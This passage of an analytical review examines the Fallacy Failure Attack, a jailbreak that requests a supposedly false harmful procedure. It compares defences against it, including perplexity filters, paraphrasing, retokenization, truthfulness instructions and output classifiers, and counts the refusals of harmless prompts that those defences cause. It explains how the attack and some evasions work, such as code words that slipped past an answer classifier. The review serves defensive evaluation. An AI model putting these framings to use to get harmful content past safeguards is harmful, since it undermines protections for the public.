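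The filter used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to calculate perplexity. The filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, so all of those requests pass. FFA only adds more ordinary English to such a request, and GPT-2 predicts ordinary English well. On GPT-3.5, the filter lowered the bypass rate from 100% to 95.6%, or by seven requests out of 160.

In paraphrasing, GPT-3.5 rewrites the prompt, and the target model sees only the new version. An attack that needs an exact string of characters rarely works after this rewriting. Retokenization breaks words into unusual pieces. A tokenizer normally starts from single characters and merges pairs that often occur together into longer tokens. Zhou and colleagues dropped 20% of these merges, so a word such as "addition" might reach the model as "add it ion".

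The table gives FFA's attack success rate under each defence.

| Model | No defence | Perplexity filter | Paraphrasing | Retokenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.1% | 84.4% | 65.6% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 70.0% | 42.5% | 46.9% |
| Gemini-Pro | 73.1% | 69.4% | 43.8% | 38.8% |
| Vicuna-7b | 90.0% | 86.2% | 63.1% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.4% | 22.5% | 31.9% | 21.9% |

Zhou and colleagues call paraphrasing generally the most effective of the three defences, but retokenization gave a lower attack success rate on every model except GPT-4. With 160 requests, chance could explain most of these gaps, though not the one on Vicuna. Paraphrasing caused more refusals on GPT-3.5, Gemini-Pro and Vicuna, which may be why they considered it more effective.

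Paraphrasing cut FFA's success rate on GPT-4 by about two fifths, and retokenization cut it on Vicuna by almost two thirds. The paper's conclusion that none of the defences effectively mitigates FFA is therefore too pessimistic about these two. Still, a defence that lets four in ten attacks through on GPT-4 is weak.

Retokenization caused hardly any refusals on Vicuna, and the bypass rate stayed at 92.5%, but far fewer of the answers were extremely harmful. The most likely reason is that a small model struggles to follow a prompt split into fragments. If so, its answers to harmless prompts would also get worse.

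The effect of paraphrasing is more surprising, because a paraphrased prompt should still be a request for a false procedure. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even subtle changes to how the prompt describes the harmful act can affect whether the model refuses. If they are right, FFA depends on its exact wording more than its two premises imply, since a model that treats false procedures as harmless should answer either version.

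### Llama 3 and requests for falsehood

Paraphrasing seemed to help the attack on Llama 3, where the success rate rose from 24.4% to 31.9%, though the rise is small enough to be chance. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the paraphraser often replaced "fallacious" and "fake" with "invalid" or "flawed", and they suspect that the milder words trigger fewer refusals.

They report that retokenization strengthened the attack on Llama 3 as well, but it did so on only two of the three measures. The model refused much less often, which raised the bypass rate from 46.3% to 73.1%, and the average harmfulness score rose slightly. The success rate fell from 24.4% to 21.9%, or from 39 requests to 35.

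Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 3 refuses to produce false content, even a false proof of a mathematical theorem. But this cannot fully explain the model's resistance, because GCG and AutoDAN, which do not ask for false content, succeeded only 8.8% and 13.8% of the time on the same model.

### The truthfulness instruction

Llama 3's behaviour suggested a fourth defence, which is to add a sentence to the FFA prompt telling the model not to lie or make untrue statements. Zhou and colleagues tried eight wordings on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, two of the most vulnerable models. Averaged across the wordings, the attack's success rate fell from 88.1% to 0% on GPT-3.5 and from 90.0% to 25% on Vicuna.

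On GPT-3.5, this one sentence worked far better than any of the three standard defences. The result fits the attack's first premise, because once the model is forbidden to write anything false, the prompt amounts to a plain request for the harmful procedure, which GPT-3.5 refuses. But the prompt now also asks for a false procedure while forbidding falsehoods, and a model might refuse because of that contradiction alone.

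The test favoured the defence in one way, because the attack prompt was not changed to counter it. An attacker who knew about the instruction could try to get around it, for example by describing the false answer as something other than a lie.

Zhou and colleagues do not recommend a ban on false content. They argue that writing fallacies is useful in areas such as mathematics and theory, and that refusing every such request would make models less versatile and block harmless queries. A teacher might want a wrong solution to 1/2 + 1/3 for pupils to correct, and researchers ask models for wrong multiple-choice options or simulated students' mistakes. The objection is plausible but untested. Zhou and colleagues did not run the instruction on harmless requests, so they do not know how many it would block. They did not measure the drawbacks of the other three defences either, although they mention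 earlier evidence that perplexity filters raise false alarms and that altering prompts can make answers worse.

### Judging the answer

A developer can avoid the ban by checking what the model writes. An output filter doesn't need to determine whether the request was innocent, or even whether the procedure works. Blocking a convincing fake along with real instructions does little harm, because few users have a good reason to want one.

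Nobody appears to have published a test of FFA against the newer defences of this kind, so the evidence for them comes from other attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the system that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. The previous version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past the answer classifier, which did not receive the prompt, by having the model use harmless-looking code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. The new system therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing.

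Giving the classifier access to the prompt might help or hurt against FFA. The prompt contains the harmful query in plain words, but it also contains the request for a false answer. If the classifier's training data included few such exchanges, the label "false" could mislead it as it misleads the model.

In tests with human attackers, the exchange classifier had 2 serious failures in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, though two failures are too few for a precise comparison. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final version, a probe checks the model's internal activity in every exchange and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on this version without finding a method that got detailed answers to all eight target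 questions. Experts had found such methods for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many of FFA's test requests, such as the one about insider trading, fall outside that range.

Developers can also train the model itself toward the same aim. The training method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 penalises unsafe answers according to their severity. It also rewards helpfulness, including indirect help, so the model can give a safe partial answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer than its earlier model o3 on requests that could have harmless or harmful uses, and that GPT-5's remaining failures were less severe. In response to FFA, a model trained this way could explain why a bogus scheme fails without setting out the steps.

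### The price in refusals and worse answers

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and side effects of paraphrasing. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the average success rate of nine attacks from 34.0% to 0.67%, a much better result than it had against FFA. But it also lowered a combined score for the quality of answers to harmless prompts from 76% to 47% and tripled the response time. On harmful prompts with no jailbreak attached, paraphrasing raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 6.5%, and from 3.7% to 10.4% on another small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Rewording may have made some requests sound milder, which Zhou and colleagues suspect also happened with FFA on Llama 3.

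Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared how much 15 defences, alone and in combination, reduced attack success on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, the two models on which FFA did best. A perplexity filter reduced the success of five representative attacks by an average of 19%, while Llama Guard, a model that screens answers, reduced it by 67%. The filter lowered a score for the quality of ordinary answers by 8.9%, and Llama Guard lowered it by 4.1%. FFA was not one of the attacks in either study.

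Both teams counted refusals on the same 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test set whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Defence | Refused without it | Refused with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Paraphrasing | 2.4% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Paraphrasing | 8.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Two guards on the prompt | 0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Guards on prompt and answer | 0% | 8.0% |
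| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Two guards on the prompt | 0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Guards on prompt and answer | 0% | 7.2% |

The paraphrasing figures come from Mia and colleagues, who also counted partial refusals, and the other figures come from Luo and Han. Even allowing for that difference, guard models appear to cause far fewer unwanted refusals than paraphrasing. The guards in the table reduced attack success by 85% to 96% on the two newer models.

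The attack success rate is of little use for judging a defence without the refusal rate on harmless prompts. Two of the 16 defences that Mia and colleagues tested stopped every harmful XSTest prompt, but they also rejected all 250 harmless ones.

Refusals are much rarer in everyday use, where few prompts are borderline. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's new classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first version. The rate is low partly because the classifiers screen only for weapons.

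### Fixed prompts on current models

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks and eight defences and found that attacks based on heuristics can have high success rates but are easy for defences to mitigate. FFA, which uses a hand-written prompt, seems to belong to this group.

Results on the newest models fit this pattern. Luo and Han left the strongest proprietary models out of their main tests partly because attacks almost never succeeded on them in pilot runs. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports about 47,000 fixed-template attempts on each of two Anthropic models, with success rates of 0.17% on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Attacks in which a second model keeps revising the prompt succeeded far more often, roughly 5% to 9% of the time.

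Those templates are an imperfect guide to FFA. They include ciphers, encodings and stock role-plays, whereas FFA states its request openly and frames it as harmless. That makes FFA closer to one-shot persuasion, and models differ much more in how well they resist persuasion. It seldom worked on Fable 5 but succeeded 7.6% of the time on its successor, Fable 5.1, so newer models are evidently not always safer. Part of the increase may be because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1.

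Older attacks can also fail completely on one model and work on another. In tests by Fang and colleagues, success rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack. DeepInception, whose fictional setting FFA sometimes uses, scored 0%.

A low success rate can also reflect a general reluctance to answer, as it partly does for Llama 3. In the two kinds of attack that Franco ran on all three models, Fable 5 gave no response to 44% of the prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that got a response, the strongest revising attack succeeded about equally often on Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%). Persuasion still succeeded less often on Fable 5 (0.7%) than on Opus 4.8 (3.1%), so Fable 5 does seem better at resisting a misleading frame.
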